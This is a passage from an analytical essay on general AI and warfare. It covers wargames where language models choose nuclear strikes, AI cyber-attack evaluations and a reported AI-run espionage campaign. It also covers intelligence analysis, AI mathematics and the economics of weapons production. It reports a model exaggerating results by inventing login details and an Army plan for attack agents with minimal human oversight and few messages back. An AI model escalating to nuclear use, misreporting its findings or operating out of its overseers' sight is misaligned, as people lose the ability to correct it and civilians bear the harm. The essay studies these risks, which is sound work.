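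The gap between 2% and 95% is smaller than it looks, because the 2% is a share of answers and the 95% is a share of games. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each. A 2% chance of a nuclear strike at each choice would produce at least one strike in nearly half of the games. Differences in the rules, the opponents or the models could explain the rest of the gap.

Inconsistency is a separate problem. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. In 24% of cases, the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, so consistent advice isn't necessarily cautious. The study didn't compare the models with humans, and it tested single multiple-choice questions rather than a developing crisis.

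These experiments show how much depends on the goal that people set. In League and Dawson's games, one added objective seems to have had a larger effect than new weapons did. Lacey's staff officers would face the same problem, because a carelessly worded aim in the commander's intent could have the same effect with no one there to correct it. The experiments don't show that today's most capable models would start a nuclear war, and several of the models tested are already old.

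### What relying on AI does to the people who judge

Lindsay thinks using AI makes human judgment worse, which matters if AI also makes that judgment more valuable. He worries about the "growing illiteracy" of officers and policymakers who depend on AI, and compares easily generated text to cheap fast food. He argues that a good intelligence assessment is partly a conversation about what matters, so a staff that skips the conversation loses something even if the finished document reads well.

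He offers no data for this. The Princeton finding that a chatbot's replies made users more confident but no better informed is closer to evidence, but it doesn't show lost skill. The crisis experiments don't test the claim, because none of them had a person using a model's advice. Armed forces could test it by having some planning teams work with AI for several months and others without it, then giving every team an exercise with the software turned off.

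The mechanism is plausible because junior analysts learn to judge sources partly by writing the routine summaries that language models now write. A shortage of good judgment could therefore develop even if Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that demand for it will rise. Lacey's proposal has the same weakness. He wants officers to understand war better than any earlier staff did, but he would have them plan with AI, which would also fight the battles that used to teach officers their trade.

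Speed can weaken people's judgment even if they remain skilled. Lacey mentions reports that early in the Gaza war, Israel's Lavender system identified targets so fast that commanders had about 20 seconds to decide on each one. Even an excellent judge with full authority to refuse couldn't weigh the farmyard case properly in that time.

### Ability and authority

"Judgment" can mean choosing what to fight for, weighing one good against another, or coping with a situation that nobody foresaw.

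Coping with the unforeseen is an ability, and there is some evidence that machines lack it for now. Payne's models predicted their opponents well until a deadline changed how GPT-5.2 behaved, and two of them then misread GPT-5.2 at the moment that decided the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game, which suggests that it was repeating history instead of examining the situation. A later model might not do that. People also often fail to foresee what an enemy will do. Goldfarb and Lindsay admit in *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a short version of their theory published in The National Interest, that almost everyone overestimated Russia in 2022.

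Weighing values is partly a skill. A model could become better than a tired lieutenant at applying a commander's priorities to a new case. But making the model more accurate wouldn't settle whether those priorities are right. In the farmyard example, two officers may agree on every fact and still rate the family's safety differently, one at 12 and the other at 4.

Choosing what to fight for is mainly a question of authority. In The National Interest, Goldfarb and Lindsay write that only people can settle questions about leaders' aims, resolve and tolerance for risk. If they mean that machines lack the ability, a very capable AI might prove them wrong by giving better advice about a country's interests than its cabinet does. If they mean that only people have the right to commit a country to war, better advice wouldn't refute them, because giving good advice doesn't give an adviser that authority.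 Lacey expects machines to outthink everyone but still leaves the decision to start a war to people.

The capability of machines can't settle whether war still depends on human judgment, but governments can still hand their authority to machines. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. These are political promises, and a government might abandon its promise if it feared losing a fast war. It could also keep the promise only formally, if a model wrote the options, estimated their consequences and recommended one, and a leader had only a few minutes to approve the recommendation.

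## What does general AI change in cyber operations and intelligence?

General AI should change cyber operations and intelligence before it changes the rest of war, because breaking into a network or reading an enemy's stolen files mostly takes computers and skill. Most other military work has physical requirements that limit what software can do. A drone needs a battery and a radio link, and an offensive needs roads, fuel and soldiers.

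A model can do cyber and intelligence work without a robot or a new weapon. Feedback is quick, since an attempt to get into a system usually works or fails at once, and the model can then try something else. Developers can run many copies of a model in parallel, as they did with the 1,200 agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Much of this work combines plentiful data with clear goals, the conditions under which Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to take over. If general AI has little military effect here, it is unlikely to have a larger one soon in fields that depend on moving physical things.

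### How well models attack simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker who already has access to the network must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

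In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower includes the kind of equipment that runs industrial plants.

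A small gain in reliability at each step can make a long attack that rarely succeeds succeed routinely. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each with the same chance of success, and one failure ends the attempt. A model would need about a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish three runs in ten, and 98.4% to finish six in ten. Real models can retry a failed step, so this is only a rough estimate.

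AISI also measures time horizons for cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

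These estimates are least certain for the best models. Only six of AISI's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. AISI also limits how much text a model can process in each attempt, to keep results comparable. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

AISI therefore built harder tests. The hardest simulates a research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from this test on December 1. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

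Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some newspapers reported a time of just over five hours, which was probably a single fast run.

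A model that failed a fifth of the time could still succeed 12 times out of 12 by luck, so that result doesn't prove a model is dependable. The models' behavior during the test matters more for the skeptics' case. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier simulations. They also investigated when they met something unexpected, which weakens the argument that a cyber agent would stall in that situation.

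### Real software and the "Critical" label

Irregular, a company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI to try GPT-6 Astra on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, which Irregular is reporting to those responsible for the products. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

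In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

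OpenAI's evidence included tests led by human experts, in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Yet Irregular concluded that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the evaluators chose different targets. Those targets may not resemble a military command network.

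A company may gain from advertising how powerful its model is, but this label also led OpenAI to delay parts of the model's development and release, and to initially limit its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Marketing alone probably doesn't explain the label.

### What the simulations leave out

| Test | Best result described above | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 6 of 10 runs | Active defenders; any penalty for setting off alarms |
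| Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 runs | Active defenders; any penalty for setting off alarms |
| Irregular's real-system challenges | 86 of 226 challenges | A complete operation against one organization |
| Zero Energy | 12 of 12 runs | People or AI responding to an intrusion; cloud services; real users |

The absence of human defenders matters most. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was there to notice an intruder and shut the network down. An intruder who sets off an alarm in a real military network can lose months of work. In Irregular's separate tests of basic skills, GPT-6 Astra improved at attacking networks and exploiting flaws but barely improved at avoiding detection, succeeding 52% of the time against 51% for the older model. Avoiding detection is especially important for armed forces, which may want to stay hidden in an enemy's network for years before a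 war.

Zero Energy was also easier than AISI intended. A setup error gave the models too much access to internal systems at the start, although they still had no login details. One standard protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, so a hostile government would have to bypass those safeguards or use a model without them.

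Other omissions made the test harder than real life. The simulated company had no forgotten old machines and no employees to trick. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team.

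AISI considers its results a minimum, since better supporting software, a larger budget or a human partner could improve them. It didn't measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker, though most armed forces may first use the models this way.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a cyber espionage campaign that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes as the first large-scale one conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it said had used Claude against about 30 organizations and got into a few. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in at a handful of decision points. Claude also exaggerated some findings, for instance by claiming to have login details that didn't work, so invented facts are a problem for spies as well as for intelligence analysts.

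Booz Allen also says that suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. The consultancy sells cyber services, and it cites this case as evidence that the US should speed up its own work. In *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that researchers found attackers had used AI to identify flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions. This finding is narrower than the headline suggests, since it doesn't mean that AI ran whole attacks alone.

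Such attacks seem to be growing more common. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Victims may have been looking harder for signs of AI, so the true rise could be smaller.

Armed forces are now paying for their own AI tools. US Cyber Command requested $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for 2027, according to Matishak's *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (2026). Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes an Army program called ECHOTRIBBLE, which The Intercept found in documents for contractors. The Army wants agents that find and disable targets in an enemy's network "with minimal human oversight" and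 send back as few messages as possible. The Army hasn't said whether a working tool exists.

Those requirements would worsen the problem of agents exceeding their instructions. Staying silent helps an agent hide, but it also keeps its commander from learning that it has gone too far. Experts told The Intercept that such agents could pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on the way to their target.

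### Does breaking in change a war?

A skeptic can accept all these results and still doubt that they matter much in war. Weisiger considers cyber operations the most plausible area for AGI to greatly outperform people. But he points out that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine, yet its attacks never disabled Ukrainian society. In the first hours of the 2022 invasion, an attack that Western governments blamed on Russia cut off users of the satellite company Viasat, but the Russian advance on Kyiv still failed.

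The record in Ukraine has at least two possible explanations, and they lead to different forecasts for AI. One is that skilled attackers are scarce. A team may need months to prepare an attack on one power company, so even a capable state can attack only a few important targets at once. AI would ease that shortage. A thousand runs like those in Zero Energy would cost about $168,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run.

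The other explanation is that cyberattacks make poor weapons. Engineers can often restore a hacked substation within days, while a missile can put it out of action for months. Attackers may not know whether an attack will work until they need it to, and using a software flaw gives the enemy a chance to find and fix it. Finding flaws faster would help attackers replace the ones they lose, and attacking many targets at once might overwhelm repair crews, but most of the damage would still be temporary. Russia faced both limits, so we can't tell from its experience which one mattered more.

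Weisiger also argues that AGI would have no reliable way into air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Attackers can sometimes get into such systems. The Stuxnet software, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached a plant with no direct internet connection, probably on equipment that someone carried in. That operation took human access and long preparation, and a smarter model would help with only part of it.

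Air gaps protect only part of a war effort, though. Railways, fuel suppliers, ports and contractors all use connected networks, and ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* notes that some old energy systems that were never designed for the internet are now exposed. An attacker could delay an army by disrupting these networks, without touching its weapons. A week's delay might matter little in a four-year war but a great deal when two states are racing to reinforce an island.

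Forecasts of the effect differ widely. Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents could be able to take over the whole internet. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make attacks faster, larger in scale and more efficient without fundamentally changing what attackers want. Even so, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The evidence so far fits the NCSC's view better, because the known campaigns look like familiar espionage and intrusion done faster. But it can't rule out Amodei's forecast, since no state has yet used today's best models without restraint in a major war.

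### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, so the balance between them depends partly on who benefits more. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Burdette and colleagues at RAND (2026), counts cyber offense against cyber defense as one of the four. It suggests that the US military look for ways to use AI to make its networks more resilient.

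Defenders have some advantages in finding flaws that nobody has reported. A software maker has the source code and can have a model search it before release, and an army can attack its own network every night without worrying about detection. OpenAI also plans to widen access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities for defensive work first.

With general AI, fast repair matters more once a flaw is public. Suppose attackers need 30 days to learn how to exploit a flaw after its fix comes out, and an army needs 20 days to install the fix everywhere, so it finishes ten days early. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three days, the army's networks are exposed for 17 days. AI could help write and test the fix, but installing it still interrupts systems that people are using. A warship at sea may not be able to install an update that nobody has tested with its weapons.

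Officials worry about this gap. Haigh wants organizations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days. Defense Daily's *ONCD Intelligence Lead Warns of AI Accelerating Cyber Attacks* reports a senior US official's warning that the traditional pace of cyber defense will be too slow once attackers widely adopt AI. These are judgments, not measurements of how quickly armed forces repair their systems.

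Many organizations are also slow to take precautions they already know about. According to ITPro, 88% of the incidents at large organizations in the NCSC's annual figures began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. AI makes such weaknesses easier to find, but fixing them requires money and management, so a defender with the best model can still lose to an attacker with a weaker one.

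The time to prepare is also getting shorter. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten. AISI warns that this doesn't show whether open models will match the latest jumps. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks comparable abilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027. A developer's safeguards offer little protection once attackers run a model on their own computers.

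### Reading more than people can read

Cyber espionage can yield more documents than an agency has people to read, and the US National Security Agency hopes AI will help. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's cybersecurity chief predicting that tasks that take days or weeks will be done "much faster". Agencies rarely publish evidence of how accurate these tools are.

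Translation is probably the simplest gain. A language model can translate a whole conversation at once and use earlier messages to make sense of later ones, so an analyst who doesn't know the language can tell which messages need a human translator. Models do worse on languages and dialects with little written text to learn from, and those may be the ones that matter in a particular conflict. People who expect eavesdroppers also use code words. An analyst who can't read the original won't notice when a fluent translation is wrong.

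Search improves because a model can look for a meaning rather than an exact word, but false alarms can far outnumber useful messages when those are rare. Suppose an agency collects a million messages, of which 100 matter. A model that finds 95 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 10,100 messages, fewer than one in 100 of them useful. If it wrongly flags only 0.1%, about one in 12 will be useful. Cutting false alarms therefore saves analysts far more time than finding the last five messages would, although one of those five might be the warning of an attack.

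Sorting images involves the same trade-off. The fivefold gain that Steckler's official credited to Claude shows that Maven can get through more material, but it doesn't measure what the system missed. People check the images a model selects but may never look at the ones it rejects. The tests on satellite photographs suggest that general models are better at naming a type of site than at finding a particular object on it, so an agency could reasonably use them to choose which airfields to examine and still rely on people to count the aircraft.

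In writing and analysis, AI mostly saves time. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes two tools from the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force. One, for the White House's World Cup task force, cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The other, developed with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Both figures come from the officer whose team built the tools, and neither measures whether the results were better.

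General AI's ability to combine sources could matter more than its ability to write faster. At the event MeriTalk covered, Garrett Lee, an executive at the technology company Broadcom, described a hypothetical AI system with access to an army's maintenance schedules, supplies, equipment records and deployments. If asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the system could produce an assessment more sensitive than any of its sources. Lee was warning armed forces about their own systems, but an enemy could try the same thing with public or stolen records. Armed forces would then have to protect many facts that look harmless on their own.

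Better analysis can't recover information that nobody recorded. An analyst may have every message a foreign leader has sent and still not know whether the leader will invade, because the leader hasn't decided. Enemies can also plant false documents, including ones written to mislead a machine. AGI would probably detect many of these, but an opponent with AGI could produce more convincing ones.

### AGI as a non-kinetic innovation

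In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025), a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, generalizes from these observations. She expects AGI to change international security mainly through information. She argues that AGI would be a non-kinetic technology, one that does no physical damage by itself, and would resemble the internet, radio or automation more than the atomic bomb. To have a military effect, it would have to be part of a weapon, a piece of infrastructure or some other physical system.

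Her examples are similar to the evidence above. AGI could make it easier to attack a pipeline or water plant through its network, or spread knowledge that governments have tried to keep restricted. It could also forge the reports that reach a president's staff. She thinks a general loss of trust in reliable sources would be more dangerous than any single forgery, because leaders and the public would no longer know what to believe.

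The category also helps explain why governments may struggle to control AGI. States have signed binding treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons, where inspectors can count stockpiles or observe tests. They have mostly settled for informal cooperation on non-kinetic technologies, as with the UN's recommendations on cyber conflict. Information tools are hard to see and have many civilian uses, and Dumbacher sees no reason AGI would be an exception.

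Her argument is weaker as a forecast of the size of the military effect. She lists automation as non-kinetic and gives precision-guided munitions as one of its results. Those weapons were central to the revolution Krepinevich described, so a non-kinetic technology can change war a great deal once armed forces build it into their equipment. She also counts autonomy as kinetic, although it is also software. Whether a technology does damage by itself is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it will eventually help to do.

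Dumbacher also says that AGI could cause strategic surprise "only if its applications are both transparent and integrated into military capabilities". The integration requirement is sound. Transparency matters for coercion, since a rival must know about a capability to fear it, but in fighting a hidden advantage can be worth more. Allied codebreakers in the Second World War helped defeat Germany partly because the Germans didn't know the Allies were reading their messages. An AI that quietly read an enemy's plans would fit Dumbacher's description of an information technology, and its value would depend on secrecy.

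## Could general AI transform war through industry and weapons research?

A better model can improve a cyberattack almost at once, but most military power consists of things people have to design, test and build. General AI could change those things indirectly, by speeding up research into better weapons and automating the factories that build them in large numbers. A state that did both much faster than its rivals might gain far more than it could from better targeting software.

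In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) take this possibility seriously because advances in general technology have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Merchants wanted the marine chronometer for navigation, for example, but it also let European navies threaten countries that had been out of reach. The paper uses undersea sensing as an illustration for AI. If AI made that field advance ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's progress by 2040, long before the submarines that navies are now ordering are retired. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues acknowledge that very few measurements of AI's effect on science exist.

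For general AI to transform war through industry and weapons research, models that are good at mathematics and programming must also be good at engineering physical objects. Faster engineering must also shorten the rest of a weapons program, including the tests. Finally, factories must be able to build the new weapons quickly and cheaply enough to matter.

### Mathematics in 2026

The evidence is strongest in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems published by the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest group. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems.

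Those problems have known answers, so results on open problems are more impressive. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results that each solve a long-standing problem or make substantial progress on one. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from a test on roughly 4,000 problems.

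On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and found that all the steps were valid. Expert forecasters had recently estimated a 10% chance that anyone, including AI, would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

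Other claims are in dispute. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers for errors within 24 hours. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) adds that only about 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI's September solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, depends on a controversial loophole. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team found that the Lean code for that solution doesn't match the written paper, though the team's leader thinks the code contains a real solution.

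Critics also question how original the results are. Scientific American reports that the key step in one Astra result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and credits the model more with superhuman patience than with a profound intellectual leap. This criticism matters less for weapons research than for mathematics, because engineers often make progress by combining known ideas, and a patient search through old papers could be very useful to them.

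### From proofs to hardware

According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), AI's skill at mathematics could speed up discoveries in engineering and medicine. But people check answers differently in mathematics than in those fields.

Checking a mathematical proof can take very little effort. A model can propose thousands of bad arguments, and the proof checker Lean will reject them all. If each family in OpenAI's release answers one problem, the release contains answers to about 9% of the problems the model received, which is an excellent result when failures use up only computer time. A missile designer who was right 9% of the time would destroy many missiles in testing. Engineers can simulate some of a design's behavior first, but a simulation is only as good as its account of the materials and conditions, and engineers run tests partly to find out what the simulation left out.

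Even in mathematics, Lean leaves some work to people. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the stated theorem, so someone has to check that the theorem matches the problem they meant to solve. Alpöge says he doesn't yet fully understand parts of his own proof. Mathematicians can accept that for a while, but an engineer who certifies a warhead as safe to store on a ship needs to know why it won't explode.

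A famous proof can also leave practical work unchanged. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten calls the proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory's predictions. Likewise, aircraft designers used the Navier–Stokes equations for decades without such a proof.

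Materials research is closer to what a weapons laboratory does, but there is much less evidence about it. Pruet and colleagues write that AI is beginning to show promise in the search for better superconductors, which could make submarine detectors more sensitive, but that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down if it lets researchers make good predictions from wrong theories and so keep those theories longer.

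Secrecy makes weapons research harder to speed up in this way. Experts could find the errors in OpenAI's manuscripts because anyone could read them. Weapons designers can show their work only to a small group with security clearances, much as OpenAI at first showed its Yang–Mills proof only to a committee of five physicists. Most records of old weapons tests are also classified, so a model can learn from them only if a government supplies them, as with military radar images.

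Codebreaking is an exception to most of this. If a model found a weakness in a widely used cipher, an intelligence agency could exploit it without a factory or a test range. Astra's results include work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the newest encryption. Software for drones that an army already owns is also a partial exception, because the army could install an improvement on thousands of them without building more.

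### Novices in a laboratory

The best controlled test of whether a model's knowledge helps people do physical work comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but no language models, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

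Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

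The models gave useful step-by-step instructions but often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. Models had already beaten experts on written biology tests, so the trial is good evidence that test scores can greatly overstate how much models help in practice.

However, the trial ended in August 2025, so it predates every model behind the mathematical results above. It also tested beginners, whereas a national weapons laboratory employs people who already have the manual skills and would notice a bad suggestion. The result is therefore more relevant to whether AI would help amateurs make weapons than to whether it would help a government make better ones.

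### More code, few more releases

Software is the field where AI has helped most, and even there much of the gain disappears before it reaches a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched people who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier and compared the change in their output. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made these gains:

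| Measure of output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes to code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model, in which people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. The model depends on how easily extra AI output can replace human effort. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which is low. At zero, neither could replace the other at all.

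A simplified version shows what that number implies. Let A be the output of the AI stage and H the human effort at the next stage, with both starting at 1 and counting equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, final output is

(½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A doubles while H stays the same, final output rises by 21%. If A grows tenfold, or even becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. Once the people downstream are fully occupied, more AI output adds almost nothing.

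The bottleneck may not be permanent. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, compared with 30% for all the tools together, so the later tools did lead to more finished software. Future models might write code that needs less review, or do the review themselves. But Demirer and colleagues also found that total app use had not risen with the number of new apps, so some of the extra software may have had little value.

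The researchers warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, and the study doesn't cover software that organizations build for their own use, which would include most military code. The gap between effort and output would probably be wider for hardware, because a missile maker has to build every missile, while a programmer can copy a finished program for free.

### A ten-year weapons program

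The same logic applies to time. In an invented example, a new missile takes ten years: three for design and analysis, four for testing, and three to set up production and build the first useful batch. The total time with AI is the sum of the time each stage still takes, and the speed-up is ten years divided by that total. The stages that AI shortens least therefore limit the overall speed-up.

| What AI does | Design | Testing | Production | Total years | Speed-up |
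|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Makes design instant | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1.43 |
| Also halves testing | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Also halves production | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.86 |

If a program spends three years on design and seven on the physical work of testing and production, AI that reduced design time to zero would save only three years. Halving the time for testing and production would save three and a half years, even if design got no faster. To make the whole program ten times faster, the pace in Pruet and colleagues' submarine example, AI would have to eliminate design time and also cut testing and production from seven years to one.

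AI could shorten testing even if each test took just as long. If better analysis meant that a missile needed two rounds of flight tests instead of four, the testing stage might take half as long. Engineers could also start several designs at once and drop the weak ones early. These methods work best when simulations are accurate, so they should help more with a variant of an existing missile than with a new kind of engine. Real programs also overlap their stages, and they lose time to funding and approval delays that better engineering can't shorten.

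### Would weapons become ten times cheaper?

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes one of the boldest claims on this question. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. He worries mainly about what a country could then do to its rivals' nuclear forces, but such a drop in cost would matter for every kind of weapon.

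He argues that aerospace is mostly office work, citing the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, and administration, legal work and sales take another 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% is the cost of making and delivering what they sell, which includes engineering, materials and bought-in parts as well as welding and assembly.

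Savings on research and administration alone would not cut costs tenfold. If AI made all the research and administration free, the companies would still pay 31–51% of their present costs, a two- to threefold saving. To reach tenfold, production costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Research would not become entirely free either, because some of its budget pays for propellant, test sites and hardware.

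Pimpale replies that the prices of bought-in parts also include much office work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and for tests to qualify the device for space, and these costs are spread over few units. He expects larger savings in defense, where there is more paperwork and engineers with security clearances earn more, while a government would need to clear an AI only once. The argument works well for star trackers and similar equipment, but qualifying a device involves shaking, heating and cooling a real one, which AI can't do by reasoning alone.

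The saving also shrinks as production grows. Suppose a missile costs $1 billion to develop and $1 million to build. If a country buys 100, each costs $11 million including its share of development, and free development would save 91%. If it buys 10,000, each costs $1.1 million, and free development would save only 9%. Cheap design helps most with satellites and other equipment that countries buy in small numbers. Pimpale's plans include tens of thousands of interceptors in space, and the cost of building them would matter much more than the cost of designing them.

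### Shells, submarines and drones

Expanding production can be hard even when the design is finished. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American plants made about 14,000 155-millimeter artillery shells a month. The Army aimed to reach 100,000 a month by late 2025 but was making only about 40,000 in mid-2025. The shell is an old design, so a brilliant designer would have helped little. The Army needed forging equipment, plants to fill the shells and more explosive, and the US had stopped making TNT in the 1980s.

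The US Navy wants two Virginia-class attack submarines a year, but its shipyards have recently built about 1.2 a year, partly because they lack experienced workers and wait a long time for parts. AI could help managers schedule the work and predict which parts will arrive late, but the shipyards would still need workers to weld the hulls.

The Navy's Constellation-class frigate supports Pimpale's argument better. Construction of the first ship began in 2022, before the design was complete, and by 2024 the ship was about three years behind schedule. Faster engineering might have prevented much of that delay.

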